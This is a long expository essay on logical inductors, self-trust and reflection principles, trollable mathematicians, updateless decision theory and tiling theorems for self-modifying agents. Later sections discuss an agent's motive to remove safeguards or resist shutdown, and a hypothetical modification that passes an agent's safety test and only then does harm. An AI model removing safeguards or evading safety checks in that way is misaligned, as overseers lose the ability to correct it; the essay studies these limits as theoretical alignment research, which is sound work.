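### A market in mathematical claims

We can picture the reasoner as posting a price every day for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy and sell at the posted prices. P_n(A), the price of A on day n, serves as the reasoner's credence in A on that day.

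A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in ordinary arithmetic. The reasoner sees the list but has to assign probabilities to sentences long before they or their negations appear on it.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy sets how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. The program must be efficiently computable, meaning that the number of steps it takes to write the strategy for day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. The amounts it trades must also vary continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps.

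We value a trader's holdings on day n by considering every way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems proved so far true. Each way gives the holdings a possible value. A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of market prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits, a condition called the logical induction criterion.

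Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 20, the trader would have risked $9.50 by then. From that day on, each share would certainly be worth a dollar, so the trader's total gains would grow by 50 cents a day without limit. The limit on losses matters because a gambler with unlimited credit can double his stake after every loss and come out ahead even at fair prices.

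A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If "A or B" is later proved, the shares will be worth at least $10, whichever of the two is true.

The criterion implies that each price must eventually settle down, because if the price of A kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. It also implies that if a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n must approach one dollar, even if its proof is far too long to have been found by then. And if no efficient method predicts distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents for digits the reasoner has no time to calculate, so the student's credence of 1/10 was reasonable.

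### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The difficulty is that trades depend on prices, and each day the algorithm has to choose prices that take those trades into account.

1. It combines many traders into one. It works through a list that includes every efficiently computable trader, adding one more each day. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could break a copy's budget. The copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2 to the power k + b. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2 in total.
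2. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, however the sentences turn out.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Consider a rule that raises the price of each sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell, keeping every price between zero and one dollar. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, the rule must leave some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that already cost a dollar and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches through sets of fractional prices until it finds one close enough to these.

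The combined trader therefore gains less than a dollar over all days. But if any efficiently computable trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do so. That copy has a fixed positive weight, and the other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so the combined trader's gains would be unlimited. Since its gains are limited, no trader on the list can exploit the market.

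The continuity condition also protects the market from paradoxical sentences such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, it would profit at any price the algorithm set. A continuous trader has to reduce its buying gradually before it starts to sell, so there is a price at which it does neither. In a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches the threshold the sentences use, whether that is 50 cents or 80.

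### What the reasoner expects of its later prices

Since the algorithm is a computation, arithmetic can express claims about its future output. The market can therefore price the claim "on day 1,000 the price of A will be above 70 cents" today, even though computing the prices for day 1,000 would take far longer than a day. The reasoner is then in the situation that Vinge's principle describes.

The self-trust theorems compare day n with a later day f(n). Here f must be a deferral function, which means that

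- f(n) is greater than n for every n;
- some program computes f(n) in a number of steps polynomial in f(n).

The later day may be n + 1 or 2ⁿ, for example. The second condition ensures that by day f(n), a trader has had enough time to compute that this is the day to wait for.

The theorems also use estimates of quantities. If X is a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a later price, the reasoner's estimate E_n(X) on day n is the average of its prices that day for the claims that X is greater than 0, greater than 1/n, greater than 2/n, and so on up to (n − 1)/n.

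The first theorem is about any sequence of such quantities X₁, X₂, ... that a program can efficiently write down. As n grows,

E_n(X_n) − E_n(E_f(n)(X_n)) approaches 0.

So the reasoner's estimate of a quantity approaches its estimate of what it will later estimate. For a sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, ..., this becomes the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call "no expected net update":

P_n(A_n) − E_n(P_f(n)(A_n)) approaches 0.

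Logical inductors satisfy the expectation form of reflection, but only in the long run, and the later self may have done much more thinking. If on each day n the reasoner expects to price the nth conjecture on a list at 90 cents on average after another year's work, its day-n price for that conjecture must approach 90 cents as n grows.

The overconfident manager showed that someone can satisfy the expectation form for a proposition and still be wrong to take her later credence in it at face value. A further theorem rules out hidden errors of that sort. Let w_n be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day f(n), through a formula that a program can efficiently write down. Then

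E_n(X_n × w_n) − E_n(E_f(n)(X_n) × w_n) approaches 0.

The weight lets us pick out some of the possible later prices. For example, if the weight is 1 when the later price is high and 0 when the price is low, an error at high prices can no longer cancel one at low prices.

### The self-trust theorem

To single out high later prices without a sudden jump, Garrabrant and colleagues use a softened threshold. Take a threshold p and a small positive margin δ, and write q for the later price P_f(n)(A_n). The weight w is

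- 0 if q is at most p;
- (q − p)/δ if q is above p but no higher than p + δ;
- 1 if q is above p + δ.

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.01, a later price of 0.69 has weight 0, a price of 0.704 has weight 0.4, and a price of 0.72 has weight 1.

The thresholds and margins may differ from day to day. A program must be able to write the margins down efficiently, while the thresholds may also depend continuously on the prices so far. Let w_n be the weight for A_n, and count A_n as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem is that, as n grows,

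E_n(A_n × w_n) is asymptotically at least p_n × E_n(w_n).

"Asymptotically at least" means that any amount by which the left-hand side falls short of the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. Dividing both sides by E_n(w_n) shows that, given that the later price of a sentence exceeds p, the present estimate of its truth is asymptotically at least p. This holds even if the reasoner currently thinks the sentence unlikely.

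This theorem follows from the theorem about weights. In the long run, the reasoner's estimate of A_n × w_n matches its estimate of q × w_n. The weight is positive only when q is above p, so q × w_n is always at least p × w_n.

A trader could make money if the theorem failed. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and there are two contracts. The first pays w dollars whether or not A is true. The second pays w dollars if A is true and nothing if it is false. If the first costs 50 cents today, self-trust requires the second to cost at least 0.7 × 50 = 35 cents. Suppose it costs only 30 cents.

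The trader buys one of the second contract for 30 cents and sells 0.7 of the first for 35 cents, which leaves it 5 cents ahead. It then waits for day f(n) and looks at the price of A:

| Later price of A | Weight w | What the trader sells on day f(n) | It receives | It owes on the first contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents or less | 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 70.4 cents | 0.4 | 0.4 of a share in A | 28.16 cents | 28 cents |
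| 72 cents | 1 | one share in A | 72 cents | 70 cents |

The second contract pays exactly what the trader will owe on the shares in A that it sells on the later day, so the payout and the debt cancel whether or not A is true. The trader keeps at least 5 cents each time. If the market underpriced the second contract in this way on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

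Until the theorem prover has checked the later price, the contracts could still lose money, given what has been proved so far. The trader must therefore wait for old bets to be settled before making too many new ones, which slows it down but doesn't stop it from eventually exploiting the market.

These trades are much like those of van Fraassen's bookie. Rescorla's objection that the bookie may misjudge the bettor's credence has little force here, because the market posts its credences as prices. A trader slightly mistaken about a price would still make nearly the right trade, since the weight changes gradually with the price.

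The other problem cases for van Fraassen's reflection principle involved drink and persuasion. The theorem doesn't cover a reasoner whose later prices will be tampered with, because the proof requires those prices to come from the same logical inductor. Otherwise, the profit might come from a fault in the later prices rather than in today's, as it did with the bettor who foresaw a persuasive tipster.

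### Why the threshold is soft

The theorem would be false if its condition were simply that the later price will be at least p. For each n, let B_n be the sentence "on day f(n), the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents", which is the market's version of the sentence B about tomorrow's credence. B_n is false if its later price is 50 cents or more, so on that supposition the reasoner's estimate of B_n should be close to 0, but the theorem would require at least 0.5. The price of "B_n is true, and its later price will be at least 50 cents" does approach zero.

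*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) attributes the problem to excessive precision. If the present reasoner could condition on the exact later price, it would have the right opinion about a sentence that the later reasoner can't settle, so deferring to the later price would be a mistake.

The softened threshold avoids this because the later price of B_n will be extremely close to 50 cents. Suppose it is 50.01 cents, and take p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The weight is then 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. As the price approaches 50 cents, the weight and both sides of the inequality shrink towards zero, which makes the inequality true but uninformative.

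With p = 0.49 and δ = 0.005, the weight is 1 for any later price above 49.5 cents. This includes prices just below 50 cents, which make B_n true, and prices just above, which make it false. The reasoner can't tell in advance which side the price will fall on, so its estimate of B_n is about 0.5, which is above 0.49, as the theorem requires.

So a logical inductor assigns B_n a probability close to 0 conditional on its later price being exactly 50 cents, but roughly 0.5 conditional on that price being extremely close to 50 cents. The 2013 theorem of Christiano and his colleagues also relied on such small margins, but it established only that a suitable probability function exists, whereas a program can calculate a logical inductor's prices.

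### Comparison with ordinary threshold trust

The listener who trusts Alice about rain defers to her forecasts at every threshold t. If the listener learns only that Alice's forecast is at least t, the listener's own credence in rain becomes at least t, and the same holds for "at most". The self-trust theorem shows that a logical inductor trusts its later prices in the "at least" direction. Applying the theorem to the negation of each sentence gives the "at most" direction, because the prices of a sentence and its negation must add up to a dollar in the limit.

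The weights can also pick out a narrow band of later prices, such as 0.59 to 0.61, again with soft edges. The theorem about weights then implies that the present estimate, conditional on the later price falling in the band, approaches the same band. This is close to van Fraassen's conditional form and is stronger than threshold trust. The cautious manager satisfies the threshold condition for her candidate even though she will settle at 0.6 when she should be at 0.8. A logical inductor can't keep expecting its later self to be too cautious in this way, because a trader could profit by buying whenever the later price was in the band.

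The theorem about weights also covers quantities other than the truth of a sentence, so it resembles total trust, which requires this sort of deference for every quantity and every threshold. But total trust is an exact condition on one person's credences at one time. The theorems for logical inductors are about what happens over an endless sequence of days, and they cover only quantities and weights that a program can efficiently describe.

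The theorem can also fail to usefully constrain estimates conditional on suppositions that the reasoner finds less and less likely. It allows a small error in E_n(A_n × w_n), and we divide by E_n(w_n) to get an estimate conditional on a high later price. If the error is 0.001, the conditional estimate can fall short of p by at most 0.002 when E_n(w_n) is 0.5, but by as much as 0.5 when E_n(w_n) is 0.002. So if the chance of a high later price shrinks as fast as the error does, the theorem gives no useful bound on the conditional estimate.

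### No deadline

The theorems don't specify how long this takes. A logical inductor might trust its later prices by day 100, or it might violate the self-trust condition badly for the first billion days. It would still be a logical inductor if its prices on those days were replaced with nonsense, because no trader can make unlimited profits from a finite number of bad days. So a reasoner can satisfy the logical induction criterion without having sensible credences today.

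Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for one kind of convergence, no program could calculate a general deadline. Suppose some program could tell us, for every theorem A and every margin ε, a day after which the price of A would always be above 1 − ε. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for a margin ε and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price is still 1 − ε or lower.

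If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't provable, the logical inductor's price for it approaches something below a dollar, so the second search succeeds. A program that supplied the deadlines would therefore let us decide whether any given sentence is provable. No program can do that in general, so the deadlines can't be computed.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It spreads its computation over every sentence and can't focus it on a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as a theoretical model of good reasoning, comparable to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but it has influenced practical ones.

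### Trust in other reasoners

A logical inductor can learn to rely on somebody else's conclusions. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After enough of them turned out to be right, Hardy had reason to believe the next one before he could prove it. Similarly, if a fast program produces only provable conjectures, the price of the nth conjecture on day n will approach a dollar as n grows.

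This trust is based on a track record and covers only the conjectures that the program produces. The self-trust theorem doesn't extend to different reasoners in general, not even to another logical inductor. Suppose two logical inductors use the same theorem prover but list their traders in a different order. For a sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, the criterion doesn't fix a single correct price, so one might settle at 0.6 and the other at 0.9. The first could know that the second's price will stay above 0.85 and still keep its own at 0.6, and no trader could make unlimited money from the disagreement by betting against either of them.

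*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers self-trust for a different sort of reasoner, a heuristic estimator, which estimates a quantity from the arguments it is given. Suppose someone gives it an argument that there is a good argument for X being large, but not the good argument itself. An estimator that trusted itself would immediately raise its estimate of X. Löb's theorem, which prevents proof systems from trusting themselves in this way, doesn't seem to apply to estimators. The paper considers self-trust plausible for them, but this remains a conjecture without a worked-out estimator.

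### Radical probabilism

A logical inductor doesn't generally conditionalize. Its prices change because a new trader joins, an old one runs out of money or a proof appears, and there is usually no single proposition E such that tomorrow's price of A is today's price of A given E. This looks irrational by Lewis's betting argument.

Richard Jeffrey, who proposed restricting reflection to reasonable changes of mind, also defended radical probabilism, the view that conditionalization is just one of many legitimate ways to learn. Abram Demski's essay "Radical Probabilism" (2020) applies this view to agents with limited computing power. Lewis's bookie needs to know beforehand how the bettor will respond if she learns that it has rained. But someone who learns by thinking may not have planned her responses, since she can't list her future thoughts in advance.

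She can still describe the effect of a thought after she has had it. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by less than some fixed number, some mathematicians became more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which is that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Suppose one of them raised her credence from 0.6 to 0.75. Her odds doubled, from 3:2 to 3:1. The proof had the same effect on her as ordinary evidence that was twice as likely if the conjecture was true as if it was false. This is called virtual evidence because she never had to say what the evidence was or how likely it had been.

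Part of Demski's essay is a dialogue in which a strict Bayesian admits he can't provide a fully Bayesian treatment of logical uncertainty, though he still hopes for one. *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski's companion essay, attributes the problem largely to assumptions Bayesians usually make without noticing.

If conditionalization is optional, something else must rule out foolish changes of mind, and for logical inductors the traders do this. A reasoner that expected its price for a claim to rise would lose money to them, and so would one whose price swung back and forth forever. But this standard depends on which traders we allow, because a program with enough computing power could simulate the reasoner, predict its next change of mind and profit from it. Demski therefore allows only traders within the limits that logical induction sets.

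A critic could reply that the result depends entirely on this choice of limit. A fair bookie shouldn't know more than the bettor could have known, and it is hard to say what someone could have known by thinking harder. The polynomial limit is one way to define this, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't claim it is the only right one. With a stricter limit on the traders, the same method would produce a faster reasoner that noticed fewer patterns.

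### Steering a mathematician with true theorems

The strict Bayesian's hope faces a more specific obstacle, which Demski calls trollability. Suppose a mathematician starts with computable credences in all the sentences of arithmetic and conditionalizes on each theorem that someone proves to her. She is trollable if a person who chooses which theorems to show her can push her credence in some sentence up and down as far and as often as he likes, even though every theorem is true.

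Let A be a sentence that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, and suppose her credence in it is 1/2. The troll looks for a theorem B to which she gives a credence of at most 1/2 on the supposition that A is true. He then shows her a proof of "if A then B", which is easy because B is provable without assuming A. She rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which removes at least half of her credence in A and none of her credence in not-A, so her odds on A fall by at least half. Ten such proofs bring her credence below 1 in 1,000. He can push it up again by showing her proofs of "if not-A then C", with C chosen in the same way.

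He never runs out of suitable theorems. If he did, she would give every theorem a credence above 1/2 supposing A is true, and so every refutable sentence a credence below 1/2. A program could then tell provable sentences from refutable ones by checking these credences, which is impossible.

The mathematician conditionalizes on the theorem but not on the fact that somebody chose to show it to her. This is the same mistake as hearing "drawer 3 is empty" from a friend and ignoring how the friend chose what to say. Demski first tried having the mathematician conditionalize on the fact that the sentence is provable, rather than on the sentence itself, but *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a troll can still steer her beliefs.

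Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way of stopping the troll. The mathematician treats the sentences she sees as random draws from a fixed distribution, except that no draw may contradict the earlier ones. Suppose A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn at each step. As long as nothing she has seen rules A out, the next sentence has at least that chance of being A, which would make A true. Her credence in A therefore can't fall below 0.001, whatever else the troll has shown her. If not-A also has a 1 in 1,000 chance, her credence in A can't rise above 0.999 either.

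Her assumption protects her even if she is quite wrong about how the troll picks his theorems. He can still move her credence between those limits, which are very wide for sentences with a very small chance of being drawn. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* builds on Eisenstat's method by drawing programs that print lists of sentences instead of drawing single sentences. This lets the mathematician give some credence to certain infinite lists.

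A reader commenting on *an untrollable mathematician illustrated* still calls logical induction the gold standard for logical uncertainty, even though it isn't exactly Bayesian. Logical inductors are untrollable too, because their prices settle down whatever order the theorems arrive in, as long as a program could generate that order. This holds even if the troll watches the prices and chooses each theorem in response. He can swing a price between 40 and 60 cents for a while, but a trader that buys low and sells high makes about 20 cents on each full swing, and the algorithm limits how much that trader can ever make.

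## Why trust in later credences is not yet trust in later decisions

An agent that trusts its later credences may still want to stop its later self from acting on them. Its later self may want different things, or other people may already have responded to a prediction of what it will do. The conditions of Good's theorem about waiting for free evidence exclude both cases.

### Changed values

Van Fraassen's 1995 paper gives an example of changed values. A boy called Pierino owns blocks and marbles. Today one block is worth three marbles to him, and he knows that in a year one marble will be worth three blocks. So he can trade three marbles for one block today, trade nine blocks for three marbles a year later, and consider each exchange fair when he makes it. He ends up with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks.

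Van Fraassen considers two common replies. One is that Pierino got something for his eight blocks, because he had an extra block to play with for a year. But then he would have preferred the first trade to keeping his marbles, and in the story he was indifferent. The other reply is that he will refuse the second trade when he sees the loss, but that contradicts the assumption that he will think the trade fair.

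Pierino makes no factual mistakes, even about his future tastes. Yet in the second trade he gives up nine blocks for marbles he now values at one block. If he judges next year's toys by his current values, he should be willing to trade up to eight blocks now for a lock on the toy box.

The example leads van Fraassen to a rule for goods that resembles General Reflection. To avoid such losses, a person must give a good a current value within the range of values he thinks he may later give it. If Pierino were sure that a block would be worth at least four marbles next year, he could lose at least one marble by selling a block today for three and buying it back then.

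This rule is harder to defend for values than for credences. If a forecaster foresees that every possible report will lower her credence in rain, she can lower it now, because her present and later credences are both estimates of whether it will rain. A woman who foresees that in ten years she will no longer care about animals has no similar reason to care less about them today. She might sensibly put money in a trust for an animal charity, so that her later self can't withdraw it.

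People's values can also conflict over time because of how they discount delayed rewards. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz found that people carry out their own plans consistently only if they discount exponentially, meaning each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. According to the online essay *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (2026), experiments have repeatedly found that animals, including humans, discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gently.

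Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Lying in on a certain morning is worth 5 at once, while getting up early is worth 8 a day later. A week before, the two options are worth 5/8 = 0.63 and 8/9 = 0.89, so she plans to get up. When the morning comes, they are worth 5 and 8/2 = 4, so she stays in bed. If she foresees this, she can set several alarms and put them out of reach. Strotz also suggested choosing the best plan that your later selves will follow, even if it isn't the best plan by your present values.

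### Being predicted

An agent can want to bind its later self even if its values never change. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, a being called Omega, which can predict a person perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks her for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $100, but only if she would have paid the $10 on heads. She knows all of this beforehand.

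Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 10 = $45 to her, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. If the coin lands heads and she conditionalizes, she becomes certain of heads. She then knows that she won't receive $100 whatever she does, and that paying will cost her $10. If she decides by her updated credences, she will refuse.

Nothing is wrong with her later credences. She will be certain of heads only if the coin has landed heads, so her credence in heads tonight, given that she will later be certain of it, is 1. She satisfies every form of reflection, and her later self will want money as much as she does now. Yet before the toss she would pay up to $45 for a device that forced her to hand over the $10. The theorems about delegation don't apply because they assume that the value of an option depends only on that option and the state of the world. Here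 the payoff on tails also depends on what she would have done on heads.

Omega needn't be perfect either. If it predicts her correctly with probability a, whether she would pay or refuse, then paying is worth 50a − 5 in advance and refusing is worth 50(1 − a), so paying is better whenever a is above 0.55.

Many people think that refusing is rational once the coin has landed heads, since the $100 is no longer on offer. They can accept everything above and conclude that she should bind herself beforehand if she can. The dispute is over what she should do if she couldn't. Threats raise the same problem. A country may deter attacks by promising to retaliate, but once it has been attacked, retaliating may only harm it further.

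### Choosing what one would have committed to

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, recommends paying. An agent that follows it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered the situation in advance. It therefore calculates expected values with its prior, the credences it had before it observed anything. Demski and colleagues suggest that the agent can be understood as maximizing the total welfare of its possible selves, so the self who sees heads gives up $10 for the benefit of the self who sees tails.

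Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, considers one observation at a time. After observing o, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

E(utility given that I do a when I observe o),

where E is the expectation under its prior. For the person who sees heads, this is $45 for paying and 0 for refusing.

Dai later found that this version can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. At each choice, it thinks it has only a 20 per cent chance of pressing green at the other, whichever button it presses now. Pressing green is then worth 0.2 × 10 = $2, and pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4. The agent reasons this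 way both times, so it presses red twice, as it thought likely, and gets $5 instead of the $10 it would have got by pressing green twice.

In 2010 Dai proposed UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, where a policy is a table that lists an action for every possible observation. An agent that compares the four possible policies here chooses to press green both times. UDT 1.0 would also choose green if nobody told the agent which choice it was making, because one entry in the table would then settle both choices.

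### When an agent has no wish to change its later self

An updateless agent already acts as it would have committed to act, so it seems to have no need for locks or alarms. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this in 2025. On their definition, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. The definition is relative to a set of possible modifications. The two agents needn't be the same individual, so it also covers a person who trusts an AI system, and an AI system that is content to let people shut it down. They want theorems of this kind because a safeguard is of little use if the system has a motive to remove it.

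A delivery robot packs its load in the morning and chooses between a north road and a south road at noon. In the morning it can also solder its circuits so that it must take the north road. For every self-modifying action, there is another that looks the same from outside but leaves the robot unmodified, such as pretending to solder. If the robot pretends to solder and then chooses the north road, it behaves just as it would have after soldering.

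The theorems need a fairness assumption because the environment could otherwise punish robots for leaving their circuits alone. Demski and colleagues count it as fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for running on the wrong kind of processor. Under their Policy Fairness assumption, two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility.

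By Theorem 1, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification if Policy Fairness holds. For any such policy, an equally good one produces the same behaviour by only pretending to self-modify, so the robot gains nothing by soldering.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The robot chooses its road in the same calculation as its load, so its morning self doesn't have to trust its noon self to work anything out. That conflicts with Vinge's principle, because a powerful agent can't compute its response to every possible situation in advance.

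Theorem 2 is about UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices. The theorem adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action in it, judged separately, must look at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. The button-presser violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but at each choice the agent values green at $2 and red at $4. At the first choice, it would also willingly rewire itself to press green at the second.

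Where the assumption holds, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot strictly preferred soldering to every ordinary morning action. By Policy Fairness, the policy of pretending and then taking the north road is as good as that of soldering. Policy Coordination then implies that pretending, judged separately, is at least as good as soldering, contradicting the supposition. Demski and colleagues raise an objection to their own theorem: the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

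Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from assumptions about how the agent reasons about its decisions. It permits only modifications that fix a single other choice and don't trigger further modifications. For the robot, the argument goes as follows:

1. Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, on the supposition that the robot will take the north road at noon. (This is a more detailed fairness assumption.)
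2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and a road.
3. The best combination is worth no more than the best ordinary morning action on the supposition that the robot will take whichever road belongs to the best combination, even if it doesn't know which road that is. Demski and colleagues call this Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The road that belongs to the best combination is the one that UDT 1.0 would choose at noon. (This is called Action Coordination, and it excludes cases like the two buttons.)
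5. The robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at noon, so supposing this adds nothing to what it already believes.

Some ordinary morning action is therefore at least as good as soldering. As Vinge's principle requires, the robot reaches this conclusion without predicting which road it will take.

### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Demski and colleagues doubt the third step most. The agent needn't know which choice it will make, but it must know how good that choice will be, or else overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider it almost a violation of Vinge's principle.

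Suppose the robot values the north road at 60 and the south road at 50. It thinks there is an even chance that a slip in its noon calculation will make the south road come out ahead, and such a slip would be no evidence about the roads. Leaving the choice to that calculation is then worth only 55 to the robot, so it would rather solder in the north road at 60. The theorem rules out this doubt by assumption, but real agents do make errors in calculation, and the possibility of error is a natural reason for not trusting a later self.

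They also describe all their theorems as sketches and acknowledge severe limits on self-modification. A permanent change could affect infinitely many later choices, and no agent can learn from experience how good such a change is, because it will never see all the consequences. The proof also places expectations inside other expectations, so it requires an agent that can assign credences to statements about its own credences. The 2013 framework of Christiano and his colleagues allows this, but no program can compute its probabilities.

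Later work has tried to relax these conditions. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski credits Garrabrant with the idea of letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate. The resulting paper, "Communication & Trust", also drops the special class of self-modifying actions, whose effects were certain. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski explains that every action now has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, and calls the paper an incremental improvement.

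An unsigned online note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, addresses the chess problem. It replaces the third step with a version that allows a fixed error, and shows that this error carries through the rest of the argument without growing. The robot's error is 5, so it can prefer soldering by at most 5. The note then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same choices and learns from the results. If the agent tries every combination of actions infinitely often, but experiments less and less frequently, the note claims that its average preference for self-modification shrinks to zero. Proving this without such experiments requires further assumptions about how the agent's choices are related.

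Even if the proofs are correct, an average error of zero is a weak guarantee. The robot could still have an error of 5 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, giving it a motive to solder on each of those days. One such day is enough for it to make a permanent modification. An agent that faces a choice only once can't learn in this way.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) continues the work on agents that act only on proofs. It avoids the Löbian obstacle by having a program prove that there will be safety proofs in the future, rather than prove safety directly. For example, the dam program could prove from its successor's code that the successor will open a gate only after finding a proof that this is safe. According to the post, the method is likely to be brittle. Anyone who wants to conclude that the dam won't overflow must also still assume that whatever the successor proves is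 true.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds limits on checking modifications in general, by constructing programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. A proposed modification could run the agent's safety test on itself and do harm only if it passes. The paper concludes that better tests alone can't remove these limits, and that the agent must restrict what it considers, for example by limiting itself to a finite set of proposals and bounding the evaluation of each.

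### The trouble with a poor prior

An updateless agent relies on its earliest credences, which may be its worst. A logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything, because the criterion it satisfies concerns only the long run. Suppose an updateless agent's prior gives credence 0.99 to the 87,653rd digit of pi being a 7, even conditional on the agent later calculating the digit and getting a 3. The agent does the calculation and gets a 3, and someone then offers it, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. The agent follows its prior and buys the ticket, which an agent that had updated would refuse.

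With a sensible prior, an updateless agent can often act as though it had updated. Demski and colleagues show this with a variation on counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely. The agent watches ten practice tosses before the toss that counts. If all ten land heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is 11/12.

If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing these same ten heads, the agent should use them as evidence, and paying has an expected loss of about 83 cents (1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10). UDT 1.1 therefore refuses, as it does whenever the chance of heads is above 10/11. But Omega might average over everything the agent could have seen in practice, and give it $100 with the probability that it would have paid. Since that prediction doesn't depend on the ten heads, the agent should ignore them and pay, as if the coin were fair.

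More generally, an updateless agent will act like an updated one if its choice in one situation has almost no effect on how it fares in other situations or on how likely those situations are. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for what an agent learns by thinking, but it is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent has only done a long calculation. They propose treating the agent's complete list of credences as the observation. The agent must then use its prior to evaluate actions given each list it might later have, but a sentence describing a whole list is far longer than any sentence to which a logical inductor has assigned a credence by that day.

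### Bayesian logical induction

In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat fills in these missing credences. He starts with a logical inductor whose prices already obey the basic laws of probability, and rounds its price lists so that only finitely many are possible each day. Sentences that describe whole price lists are so long that he can assign them new prices without affecting whether the reasoner is a logical inductor. He chooses those prices to meet two main conditions:

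1. Today's credence in A, given that the price list on some later day will be q, is the price that q gives to A.
2. Today's credence in A is the average of the prices that tomorrow's possible lists give to A, weighted by today's credence in each list.

The first condition is the whole-function form of reflection, and the second is the expectation form. Logical inductors approximately satisfy conditions like these in the long run, but Eisenstat requires them to hold exactly from the first day.

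Suppose the price of A is 0.6 today, and the reasoner thinks tomorrow's list is equally likely to price it at 0.7 or 0.5. If the price is then 0.7, we can describe the change as conditioning on the sentence that states tomorrow's list. So a reasoner that changes its mind by thinking can count as a Bayesian, much as, by Huttegger's theorem, a change of mind can be represented as conditioning when a general form of reflection holds. An updateless agent can then use these sentences as its observations. In the ticket example, the prior credence in a 7, conditional on a later price list that puts it near zero, would also be near zero, so the agent would refuse to buy.

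The conditions are still too weak, because a reasoner could also meet them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have given probability zero to any change that did occur. Its other credences would probably contradict this certainty, because a logical inductor learns that its prices do change. Demski and colleagues therefore regard the proposal as incomplete. They conjecture that it would support a tiling theorem with a few more conditions, for example that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. According to Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, Eisenstat had already proved a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction. The unsigned note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims a tiling result for updateless agents that use Eisenstat's Bayesian version of logical induction, under further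 assumptions.

### Agents that are right to distrust themselves

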